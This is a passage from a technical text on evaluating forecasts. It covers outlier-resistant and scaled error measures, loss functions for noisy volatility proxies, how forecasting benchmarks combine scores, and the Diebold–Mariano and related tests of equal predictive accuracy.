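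A capped mean reflects how many errors exceed the limit but not by how much. The limit can decide the ranking, since B moves ahead if the cap on squared loss is above 301 or the Huber threshold is above about 5.5. A forecaster should therefore fix such limits before looking at the errors, for example at a multiple of the usual variation in the series.

The geometric mean limits the effect of huge ratios but is very sensitive to tiny ones. One exact forecast makes it zero, however bad the other forecasts are. If A missed by 0.000001 on a date when B missed by 2, that date would count about as much as 21 dates on which A's error was half of B's.

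Win rates and ranks ignore the size of each win, and ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Suppose method X beats method Y on three of five series. A third method then enters, coming last on those three series and finishing behind Y but ahead of X on the other two. X now has an average rank of 1.8 and Y has 1.6, so Y moves ahead although neither method's forecasts have changed.

Resistant measures can also change which forecast scores best. For the spare part, a forecast of zero has a median absolute error of 0, which is a perfect score, even though it misses every sale. With a Huber threshold of 2, the best forecast is about 0.86, between the median and the mean.

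### Percentage and scaled errors

If a forecaster averages errors in their original units across many series, the largest series dominate the average. Dividing each error by a measure of its series' size prevents this, but a denominator close to zero can turn an ordinary error into an outlier.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the outcome. An error of 5 is 5% of an outcome of 100 but 5,000% of an outcome of 0.1, and the percentage is undefined when the outcome is zero. Some software skips zero outcomes, which leaves those dates out of the average. MAPE also favours low forecasts. If outcomes are positive, a forecast of zero always has an error of 100%, whereas the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit.

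The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides the absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, which limits the result to 200%. But if the outcome is zero, forecasts of 0.01 and 1,000 both score 200%. Despite its name, sMAPE also isn't symmetric, because it gives a larger error when a forecast is too low than when it is too high by the same amount. For an outcome of 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67% and a forecast of 150 scores 40%. Dividing the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all absolute outcomes is safer, since a single outcome near zero then has little effect.

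Dividing each error by a benchmark's error on the same date has a similar weakness. On the five dates in the small series, the three-observation rolling mean had absolute errors of 2.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, and the naive forecast had 1.9, 1.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The average of the five ratios is 1.93, which makes the rolling mean look almost twice as bad as the naive forecast, even though it looks slightly better by the ratio of the two MAEs, 0.98. The high average comes mainly from two dates on which the naive forecast happened to miss by only 0.2.

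Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that many common measures break down in ordinary situations. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard for comparisons across series:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{t}|e_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{s=2}^{T}|y_s-y_{s-1}|}.$$

The denominator of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average absolute change over the $T$ observations before the evaluation begins, which is also the MAE of a naive forecast over that period. Every error in a series has the same denominator, so scaling cannot change the ranking of methods within that series, and an outcome near zero does not inflate its scaled error. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supports using MASE because, unlike various other criteria, it suits the standard tests of equal accuracy.

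A series with a nearly constant history can dominate the average MASE. Suppose the 20 past values of a series are identical except for one step of 0.1. The average absolute change is about 0.0053, and dividing an error of 1 by it gives a scaled error of about 190. If 99 other series each have a MASE of 1, this series raises the average to 2.89. If the history is completely constant, MASE is undefined because the average change is zero.

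Recomputing the denominator from every short rolling window makes the scale unstable. In the small series, the average absolute change is 1.8 in the window 10.1, 12.0, 10.3 but only 0.2 in the window 10.3, 10.1, 9.9, so the same error would count nine times as much in the second window. Using a single denominator from a longer history avoids this.

A MASE above 1 does not prove that a naive forecast would have done better. The denominator measures past one-step changes, and forecasting several steps ahead is harder. A structural break at the start of the evaluation can also make every method's errors larger than past changes.

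Any ratio needs the same care. Zhao and colleagues divided each model's error on corrupted histories by its error on clean ones. Corruption raised the MSE of two neural networks by similar amounts, 21.1 for N-BEATS and 23.2 for FEDformer, but their ratios were 55 and 23 because N-BEATS had the smaller error on clean histories. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the absolute increase alongside the ratio. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use a measure that divides by the size of a change they introduce into a series. Before any model makes a forecast, they exclude cases in which that change is too small to measure.

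### When the outcome is a noisy estimate

Nobody observes volatility directly, so evaluators compare forecasts with a stand-in, such as the day's squared return. If returns average zero, the squared return equals the true variance on average, but it is very noisy. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, derives which loss functions rank forecasts correctly despite this noise.

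The table gives the forecast with the lowest expected loss when returns are normal and the squared return stands in for the true variance, $\sigma^2$.

| Loss | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sigma^2$ |
| QLIKE | $\sigma^2$ |
| Squared error of standard deviations | $0.64\,\sigma^2$ |
| Absolute error | $0.455\,\sigma^2$ |
| Squared error of logarithms | $0.28\,\sigma^2$ |
| Absolute error ÷ forecast | $2.37\,\sigma^2$ |
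| Squared error ÷ squared forecast | $3\,\sigma^2$ |

Researchers turned to absolute loss and similar measures to stop a few extreme days from deciding their comparisons of variance forecasts, but Patton shows that this can lead them to select the worse forecast. Under absolute loss, a forecast equal to the true variance, $\sigma^2$, would score worse than a forecast of $0.455\,\sigma^2$, because the latter is the median squared return.

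Squared loss avoids the problem because the noise adds the same amount to every method's expected loss. If the stand-in is $\sigma^2+u$, where the noise $u$ averages zero given what the forecaster knew, and $h$ is the forecast, then

$$E(\sigma^2+u-h)^2=E(\sigma^2-h)^2+E(u^2).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast. In QLIKE, the forecast appears only in $\log h$ and in the stand-in divided by $h$. The noise enters only the second of these, and enters it linearly, so it averages out.

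Patton calls these losses "robust" because their rankings hold despite noise in the stand-in, but notes that they are generally sensitive to outliers. The mean QLIKE for Mastercard shows this sensitivity.

A more accurate stand-in for the true variance reduces the distortion. If the variance is constant during the day, the sum of 78 squared five-minute returns has a median of about 0.99 times the true variance. Absolute loss would then do little harm if forecasters knew the day's variance in advance. But tomorrow's variance is uncertain and its distribution is usually skewed to the right, so absolute loss still favours forecasts below the mean.

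Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to the common practice of using only losses that meet Patton's condition, because two such losses can rank forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose the true variance is 1 on a calm day and 100 on a turbulent one. One method forecasts 1 and 80, and another forecasts 0.2 and 100. The second has a far lower MSE (0.32 against 200), but the first has a far lower QLIKE (0.01 against 1.20). MSE gives most weight to the turbulent day, while QLIKE depends on proportional errors and heavily penalises the low forecast on the calm day.

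Patton's condition rules out some loss functions for anyone who wants to forecast the variance, but leaves a choice among the rest. It does not apply to a user whose actual losses from forecast errors follow one of the excluded functions because, as Patton points out, such a user needs a forecast of something other than the variance.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the dates on which a crisis occurred can rank a worse forecast above a better one, even if crises are what the evaluator cares about. Commentators judged forecasters in a similar way after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when they credited the economists who had predicted it with superior ability. The table gives the scores from the *Forecaster's Dilemma* simulation, where this kind of selection reversed the ranking of the ideal forecast and a misguided one that always added 2.5 to it.

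| Forecast | MAE, all dates | MSE, all dates | MAE, outcomes above 1.64 | MSE, outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Ideal plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

Each outcome in the simulation is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. When an outcome is very high, the noise is usually high too, and no forecaster could have predicted the noise. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the exaggerated forecast averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. Scoring forecasts only on dates with very high outcomes therefore favours a forecaster who always exaggerates.

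The evaluator can instead select dates by something known beforehand, such as the forecast itself or current volatility. Selecting dates with high forecasts does not penalise an ideal forecast of the mean, because it is correct on average across those dates. This selection also fairly measures how accurate the forecasts are when they indicate trouble, which is useful in practice.

For point forecasts, *Forecaster's Dilemma* finds no obvious way to put more weight on extreme outcomes without favouring forecasters who constantly predict disaster. Probability forecasts give the evaluator more options. One is to score the predicted probability of exceeding each of several high thresholds and average over all dates, including those when no threshold was exceeded, so that false alarms worsen a forecaster's score.

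### When large errors should count in full

A large error should keep its full weight if it causes an equally large loss. Suppose a power company pays €1 for each unit of error up to 5, and €20 for each further unit because its reserves have run out. Method A then costs €6.04 per date on average and method B costs €2. B is cheaper whenever a unit beyond the reserve costs more than about €3.84. A median or a capped loss would understate the error that the company most needs to avoid.

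Costs can also depend on the direction of the error. If running short of the spare part costs nine times as much per unit as having one left over, the shop should stock 10 units every week, at an expected cost of 7. Stocking the mean of 3 would cost 21, and stocking the median of 0 would cost 27. The best forecast is then the 90th percentile of sales, which minimizes the expected value of a measure that weights shortages nine times as heavily as leftovers.

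If some dates matter more than others, the evaluator can fix their weights in advance. In Walmart's competition to forecast its store sales, errors in holiday weeks counted five times as much as errors in other weeks. The organisers could choose these weights from the calendar, without looking at sales, so they avoided the forecaster's dilemma.

Small differences in average error may also matter a great deal to the user. Pollok forecast the daily variance of the companies in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019 and used the forecasts to build portfolios of options. Few methods clearly beat the benchmark on standard error measures, yet small improvements on those measures could produce economically significant gains in the portfolios. Conversely, Hewamalage and colleagues cite a study of retail sales in which simple methods sometimes led to better inventory decisions than sophisticated machine-learning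 models.

### How forecasting benchmarks combine scores

Benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models average over many datasets, so one task with very large errors can dominate the result, just as one such date can. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) divides each model's MASE on each of 100 tasks by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. It limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, then takes the geometric mean. It also reports win rates. Qiao and colleagues take a geometric mean of similar ratios across the 98 tasks in TIME, and *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also takes the geometric mean of MASE.

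Suppose a model equals the seasonal naive forecast on 99 tasks and has an error 10,000 times as large on the last one.

| Average | Score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 101 |
| Geometric mean | 1.10 |
| Geometric mean, ratios limited to 100 | 1.05 |

An arithmetic mean of 101 gives almost no information about the other 99 tasks. But a model whose errors were 5% larger than the benchmark's on every task would also score 1.05, and few users would consider those two models equally safe. The limit also makes an error 100 times the benchmark's count the same as one a million times as large.

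If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the seasonal naive score for that task. The model in the example would improve from 1.05 to 1.00 by crashing instead of producing an absurd forecast. This is reasonable if users would fall back on the seasonal naive forecast after a crash, as they might with a forecast filter. The number of failures should then appear next to the score.

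The geometric mean across tasks protects only against extreme tasks. Within each task, fev-bench and TIME average the errors arithmetically, so one extreme forecast can still determine that task's ratio. A rolling-window evaluation of a single series amounts to one task, so the geometric mean does not protect it.

Qiao and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed when they averaged over individual series instead of tasks, and they regard the right level of averaging as an open question. Their plots of the forecasts also showed that models often predicted nearly flat lines on highly variable series, which could still score well. In one case, TimesFM 2.5 had a favourable MASE of 0.66 but missed the spikes entirely. Because MASE uses absolute errors, a flat forecast near the median can score best when the timing of spikes is unpredictable, but such a forecast is of little use to someone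 who has to prepare for them.

Medians raise a similar problem. They are the better guide to a typical fault, but they can hide the fact that some models occasionally fail far more severely than others. Zhao and colleagues found that a handful of extreme cases dominated the mean error on corrupted histories, so they ranked their 21 models by the median percentage increase in error. The pretrained model Moirai came 10th on this measure, but only 19th by mean error. Another neural network, iTransformer, came last by the median, although its mean error was about half that of the pretrained model Chronos.

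Any single score also hides differences between types of series. Zhang and colleagues found that, on real data with a particular feature such as a trend, models chosen for their results on that feature made better forecasts than the model that ranked first overall.

### What to report

A forecaster can report one accuracy measure tied to the decision the forecast supports, one measure that outliers barely affect, and the distribution of the errors.

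| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per date | €6.04 | €2.00 |
| Median absolute error | 1 | 2 |
| 90th percentile of absolute errors | 1 | 2 |
| Errors above 5 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Largest absolute error | 30 | 2 |

B has the lower cost because of a single error, as the last two rows show. If the costs are unknown, MSE is a sensible first measure when the user wants the mean, and MAE when the user wants the median. The resistant measure should be computed on the same dates for both methods, and any cap or threshold should be reported with the result. With hundreds of forecasts, a plot of the sorted absolute errors on a logarithmic scale shows both the typical errors and the extremes.

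The forecaster should choose the first measure before seeing the results and, where possible, also use it to estimate the models and select the window length. A does better on seven of the eight measures in the earlier table, so a forecaster who chose the measure afterwards could easily justify choosing A, even though B costs the company a third as much.

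## Testing whether one method forecasts better than another

After choosing a loss function, a forecaster has to judge whether chance alone could explain the difference between two methods' average losses. The usual test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, is a t-test on the loss differences.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

For each date, subtract method B's loss from method A's to get the loss difference $d_t$. Negative values favour A, which is the reverse of the sign in the cumulative plot. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero, and the statistic divides the mean difference by its standard error:

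$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt n}.$$

The test assumes that the differences are stationary, that they become less dependent the further apart they are in time, and that their mean follows a central limit theorem (*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, 2024). The statistic is then approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

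If the differences are independent, $\hat\omega^2$ is their ordinary variance. If they are correlated over time, a common estimate adds their covariances:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{j}{M+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ dates apart. The correction can be large. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further date, the true $\omega^2$ is three times the ordinary variance, and an uncorrected statistic of 3 should be about 1.7.

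Choosing $M$ is harder with rolling windows because neighbouring windows share most of their data, and so most of their estimation error. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that one-step-ahead loss differences can therefore be correlated over as many as $W-1$ dates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* notes that the errors of ideal forecasts $k$ steps ahead are correlated over at most $k-1$ dates, which suggests no correction for one-step-ahead forecasts. A record of 100 forecasts is too short to estimate dozens of covariances well, so McCracken used a rule that increases $M$ slowly with $n$. In simulations with two equally accurate methods, the 5% test then rejected equal accuracy 3% to 9% of the time one step ahead, and up to 20% of the time at longer horizons when there were few forecasts.

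The estimate $\hat\omega$ is noisy in a short record. "Fixed-smoothing" critical values allow for this noise. With 100 forecasts and $M=10$, the fixed-smoothing critical value is about 2.26, compared with the normal value of 1.96. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, repeats an earlier comparison in which some results were significant with normal critical values but not with fixed-smoothing ones.

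### One large loss difference

In the earlier example, method A has 99 errors of size 1 and one of 30, and method B has 100 errors of size 2. Under squared loss, A's loss minus B's is −3 on 99 dates and 896 on the other. The mean difference is 5.99 and its standard error, ignoring dependence, is 8.94, so the test statistic is 0.67. Under absolute loss, the mean is −0.71, the standard error is 0.29 and the statistic is −2.46. A therefore looks worse under squared loss, though not significantly, and significantly better under absolute loss.

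The next table varies A's large error.

| Large error | Statistic, squared loss | Statistic, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.04 | −10.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 | −2.46 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3,000 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Both columns approach 1, however bad the error becomes. Suppose one difference, $D$, is so large that the others are negligible. The mean is then about $D/n$, and the variance is about $D^2/n-D^2/n^2$. Dividing the variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of $(|D|/n)\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. The size of $D$ cancels from the ratio, which leaves

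$$|\text{DM}|\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}},$$

or 1.005 for 100 forecasts. The large difference inflates the mean and the standard error together.

A date that reverses the ranking can therefore also make any difference between the methods look statistically insignificant. The test then cannot detect A's real advantage on the other 99 dates, so an insignificant result in such a record is not evidence that the methods are equally good.

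### Moment conditions and short windows

The normal approximation needs loss differences with slightly more than two finite moments, as Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, explain. Whether short windows meet this condition depends on the loss. Under squared loss,

$$d_t=e_{A,t}^2-e_{B,t}^2=(e_{A,t}-e_{B,t})(e_{A,t}+e_{B,t}).$$

The first factor is, up to sign, the gap between the two forecasts. If the outcome is extreme but both forecasts are ordinary, the gap stays small and $d_t$ grows only in proportion to the outcome. If one forecast is extreme, both factors are large and $d_t$ grows with the square of that forecast, which halves the tail index. Under absolute loss, $d_t$ cannot exceed the gap between the forecasts, so an extreme outcome alone cannot make it large.

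The tail index of extreme forecasts must therefore be above 4 for squared loss and above 2 for absolute loss. For a regression on independent normal predictors, that index is $W-p+1$, so the window needs at least $p+4$ observations for squared loss and $p+2$ for absolute loss. With four predictors, the minimums are 8 and 6 observations. A forecast filter with fixed limits removes this source of infinite variance, but under squared loss the outcomes still need a tail index above 2.

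Frederiksen and colleagues simulated the case where the variance is infinite. The next table shows the percentage of simulations in which 5% tests wrongly rejected equal accuracy when nine tenths of the extreme differences went against the same method. The last two columns show the results for their alternative test, which uses subsampling.

| Tail index of the differences | DM, 1,000 forecasts | DM, 100,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 1,000 | Subsampling, 100,000 |
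|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 50.4 | 15.1 |
| 1.3 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 1.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Adding more forecasts barely improves the standard test when the tail is very heavy. When extremes were equally likely in both directions, the test's rejection rate stayed between 3% and 8%, so the problem comes from heavy tails combined with skewness. Short windows can easily produce both, for example when an unstable regression is compared with a rolling mean.

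The 100-error example shows how skewness can make the test unreliable even when the variance is finite. If A's large errors occur on average once in 300 forecasts, the two methods have equal expected squared losses, but about 72% of records of 100 forecasts contain no large error. In those records every difference is −3, and with a little noise added to keep the standard error above zero, A would appear significantly better. B would appear significantly better only if A made at least five large errors in 100 forecasts, so nearly all the false positives favour the method with rare, very large errors.

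If the true rate of large errors is one in 100, B is the better method, but 37% of records contain no large error and strongly favour A. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls a significant result in the wrong direction a type III error. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for forecasts of a range, which users score by the range's width and by the outcomes that fall outside it. If the record is expected to contain few outcomes outside the range, every valid test has almost no power, so the Diebold–Mariano test's extra rejections are errors.

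### Subsampling, sign and rank tests

Subsampling takes the critical values from the record itself. Frederiksen and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Compute $T=\sum d_t/\sqrt{\sum d_t^2}$ for the whole record.
2. Compute the same ratio for every run of $b$ consecutive dates, with $b$ equal to $1.5\sqrt n$, rounded down.
3. Reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if $T$ lies outside the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those ratios.

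For 100 forecasts, $b$ is 15 and there are 86 runs. If A's large error falls on date 50, 15 of the runs contain it. Under absolute loss, $T$ is −2.39, which lies between the critical values of −3.87 and 0.50, so the advantage that was significant under the standard test no longer is. A hundred forecasts are too few to rely on either result, since the smallest sample in the simulations was 1,000.

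The choice of test also mattered in real data. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting value-at-risk for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar, on 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. Three of the methods used plain rolling windows of 125, 250 and 500 days. One volatility model beat all nine competitors by the standard test, but its lead over the three rolling windows was not significant by the subsampling test. In the comparison with the 500-day window, the loss differences had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and the rolling window had the greater loss in 86% of the largest differences. The data therefore leave open whether the rolling window was as good as the volatility model.

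The two tests had similar power when the variance was finite, so subsampling does little harm when it is unnecessary. But if the tail index is below 1, the expected loss difference does not exist, and a forecaster who wants to compare average losses needs a different loss function.

A sign test uses the win rate. If each method were equally likely to win on each date, the chance of a rate as lopsided as A's 99% would be below one in $10^{27}$. The signed-rank test replaces each difference with its rank by size, so A's large error counts for 100 out of a total of 5,050, and the standardised result is −9.6 in A's favour. Both tests resist outliers, but the sign test concerns the median difference, and the signed-rank test can stand in for a test of the mean only if the differences are symmetric, which they are not here. A forecaster can use these tests to learn which method is usually closer,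 with a correction if the dates are dependent, but not to learn which has the lower expected loss.

The ordinary bootstrap, which repeatedly draws $n$ dates with replacement, does test the mean. But 37% of these samples would omit A's large error and the rest would include it at least once, so the 95% interval for the mean squared loss difference, from −3 to 24, depends only on how often that date is drawn. The bootstrap also fails when the variance is infinite, and no form of resampling can add large errors that the record does not contain.

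### Comparing methods and comparing models

A rolling-window comparison can ask whether one forecasting method (the model, estimator and window together) does better than another, or whether one model would do better than another if their coefficients were known. The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a fifth predictor lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.95. The formula for normal predictors gives these expected squared errors.

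| | Four predictors | Five predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients known | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Window of 60 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Window of 20 | 1.27 | 1.29 |

The larger model is better, but it makes worse forecasts when its coefficients are estimated from 20 observations. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003; final version 2006) argue that a forecaster choosing between methods needs to compare them using estimated coefficients. In their theory, the window length stays bounded as the number of forecasts grows, so estimation error never disappears.

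West's 1996 theory is for comparing models. The forecasts still contain estimation error, so the standard error generally needs a correction that depends on the estimation scheme and on the number of forecasts relative to the window length. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, list cases where the correction is unnecessary. One is when there are few forecasts relative to the window length, which is rare when the window is short. Another is when MSE is used to compare two models estimated by least squares and neither model is a special case of the other.

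If one model contains the other, a test of models amounts to testing whether the larger model's extra coefficients are zero, so it can favour the larger model even when that model's recorded forecasts had the higher MSE. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later*, objects that the Diebold-Mariano test was designed to compare forecasts, and that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for comparing models. A test of methods is more useful than a test of models to someone who has to forecast from 20 observations.

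Giacomini and White also propose a stricter null hypothesis, that nothing known today helps to predict which method will do better next. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this hypothesis cannot hold under rolling estimation. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed an exception, but it is contrived because, under squared loss, the best possible forecast has to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts at every date. Failure to reject the hypothesis should therefore not be read as support for it, especially as McCracken found that the test usually had low power.

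### A case in which the test of methods fails

Giacomini and White allowed for fixed estimation as well as rolling windows. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the two methods are equally accurate but the test statistic grows without limit. McCracken (2019) works through the algebra.

In a simple example, a series is a constant $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. One method always forecasts zero, and the other forecasts the mean of the first $R$ observations. Their expected squared errors are $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ and $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/R$, which are equal if $\mu^2=\sigma^2/R$.

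That equality holds on average over many possible histories. In any single history, the estimated mean is off by a fixed amount, $\bar\varepsilon$, the average noise in the first $R$ observations. The average loss of the zero forecast minus that of the estimated mean converges to $\mu^2-\bar\varepsilon^2$, which is almost never zero. With $R=25$ and $\sigma=1$, the equality holds at $\mu=0.2$. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the average difference approaches 0.03, and the statistic is around 1.6 after 1,000 forecasts and 5 after 10,000.

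In this example, the forecaster estimates the coefficients once and keeps them, so all the loss differences share the same estimation error. They are stationary, but their correlation never fades, and the test of equal expected losses fails. Rolling estimation avoids this failure because each observation eventually leaves the window, but the long correlation between neighbouring windows remains. Zhu and Timmermann also report that Giacomini and White's approach can reject equal average accuracy far too often.

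### Trying many window lengths

A researcher who tests several windows and reports the best result will find significant differences too often. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 40%. Tests on different windows share data, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, report from their earlier work on linear regressions that searching over the forecast start date can raise the rejection rate from 5% to more than 20%.

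Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, note that exchange-rate studies commonly report results for a single window size, ranging from 42 to 216 observations across studies. An arbitrary window size may miss predictive ability that another would reveal. Inoue and Rossi therefore compute the test statistic for every window size in a range and take either the largest value or the average. The critical values come from the distribution of that maximum or average, so they account for trying many window sizes. Inoue and Rossi recommend a range from 15% to 85% of the sample, fixed in advance because researchers could search over ranges too. They provide a separate version of the test for windows that stay short as the sample grows.

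Their evidence that economic models can predict exchange rates was much stronger, after allowing for the search across window sizes, than the evidence in earlier single-window studies. In several cases, the models forecast better than a random walk when estimated on short windows, possibly because the coefficients change over time.

Hansen and Timmermann's correction also uses the strongest result found in the search. According to Inoue and Rossi, it applies to expanding windows and nested models (where one model contains the other), so it is less suited to rolling forecasts.

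A forecaster can also avoid the problem by choosing the window at each date using only past data. The selection rule is then part of the method, so the method needs only one test. This works only if the forecaster has not tried many selection rules on the same data.

### Performance that changes over time

If one method forecasts better than another in the first half of a record and worse by the same amount in the second, the mean difference is zero and the Diebold–Mariano test finds no difference between them. Rossi therefore recommends local measures of performance for unstable series. She also notes that a model's accuracy can change without breaks in its coefficients, and that such breaks don't necessarily change its accuracy.

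Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, from 2010, applies the same idea as the Diebold–Mariano test to a moving block of $m$ loss differences:

$$F_j=\frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt m}\sum_{t=j+1}^{j+m}d_t.$$

The forecaster plots $F_j$ and rejects the hypothesis that the methods were equally accurate throughout the record if the line ever crosses a critical value. At the 5% level, that value is about 3.18 for blocks covering a fifth of the record, higher than the usual 1.96 because the line has many chances to cross. Unlike the cumulative plot, the test shows how large a swing chance could produce.

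An outlier makes the line in this plot jump, stay level for exactly the length of the block and then drop back. In the 100-error example with squared loss, blocks of 20 and the large error on date 50, $F_j$ is 2.10 for the 20 blocks that contain that date and −0.15 for all the others. A lasting change in performance would move the line gradually as new differences replaced old ones.

The large error also increases $\hat\omega$, which is why A's steady advantage on the other dates appears as only −0.15. As the error grows, the plateau approaches about $\sqrt{n/m}$. With blocks of a fifth of the record, this is 2.24, below the critical value, so one outlier alone cannot cause a rejection. With blocks of a twentieth, it is 4.47, above the critical value. A forecaster who uses very short blocks should therefore check whether a rejection comes from one date.

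Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, explain that the fluctuation test can also miss brief differences in accuracy, and that changing volatility can distort its rejection rate, whereas the full-sample Diebold–Mariano test can allow for such changes. They propose a version whose blocks shrink towards zero as a share of the record as the record grows. This also removes the effect of estimation error in large samples, so an evaluator can compare models without knowing how the forecasters estimated them. But under squared loss their theory assumes that forecast errors have slightly more than four finite moments, and a single outlier has more influence in a shorter block.

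Demetrescu and colleagues applied the test to professional forecasts of US output, housing starts, inflation and unemployment. Typically, the professionals outperformed autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions, which were usually short, and did about as well in calmer times. A test of the average difference often fails to detect such a pattern.
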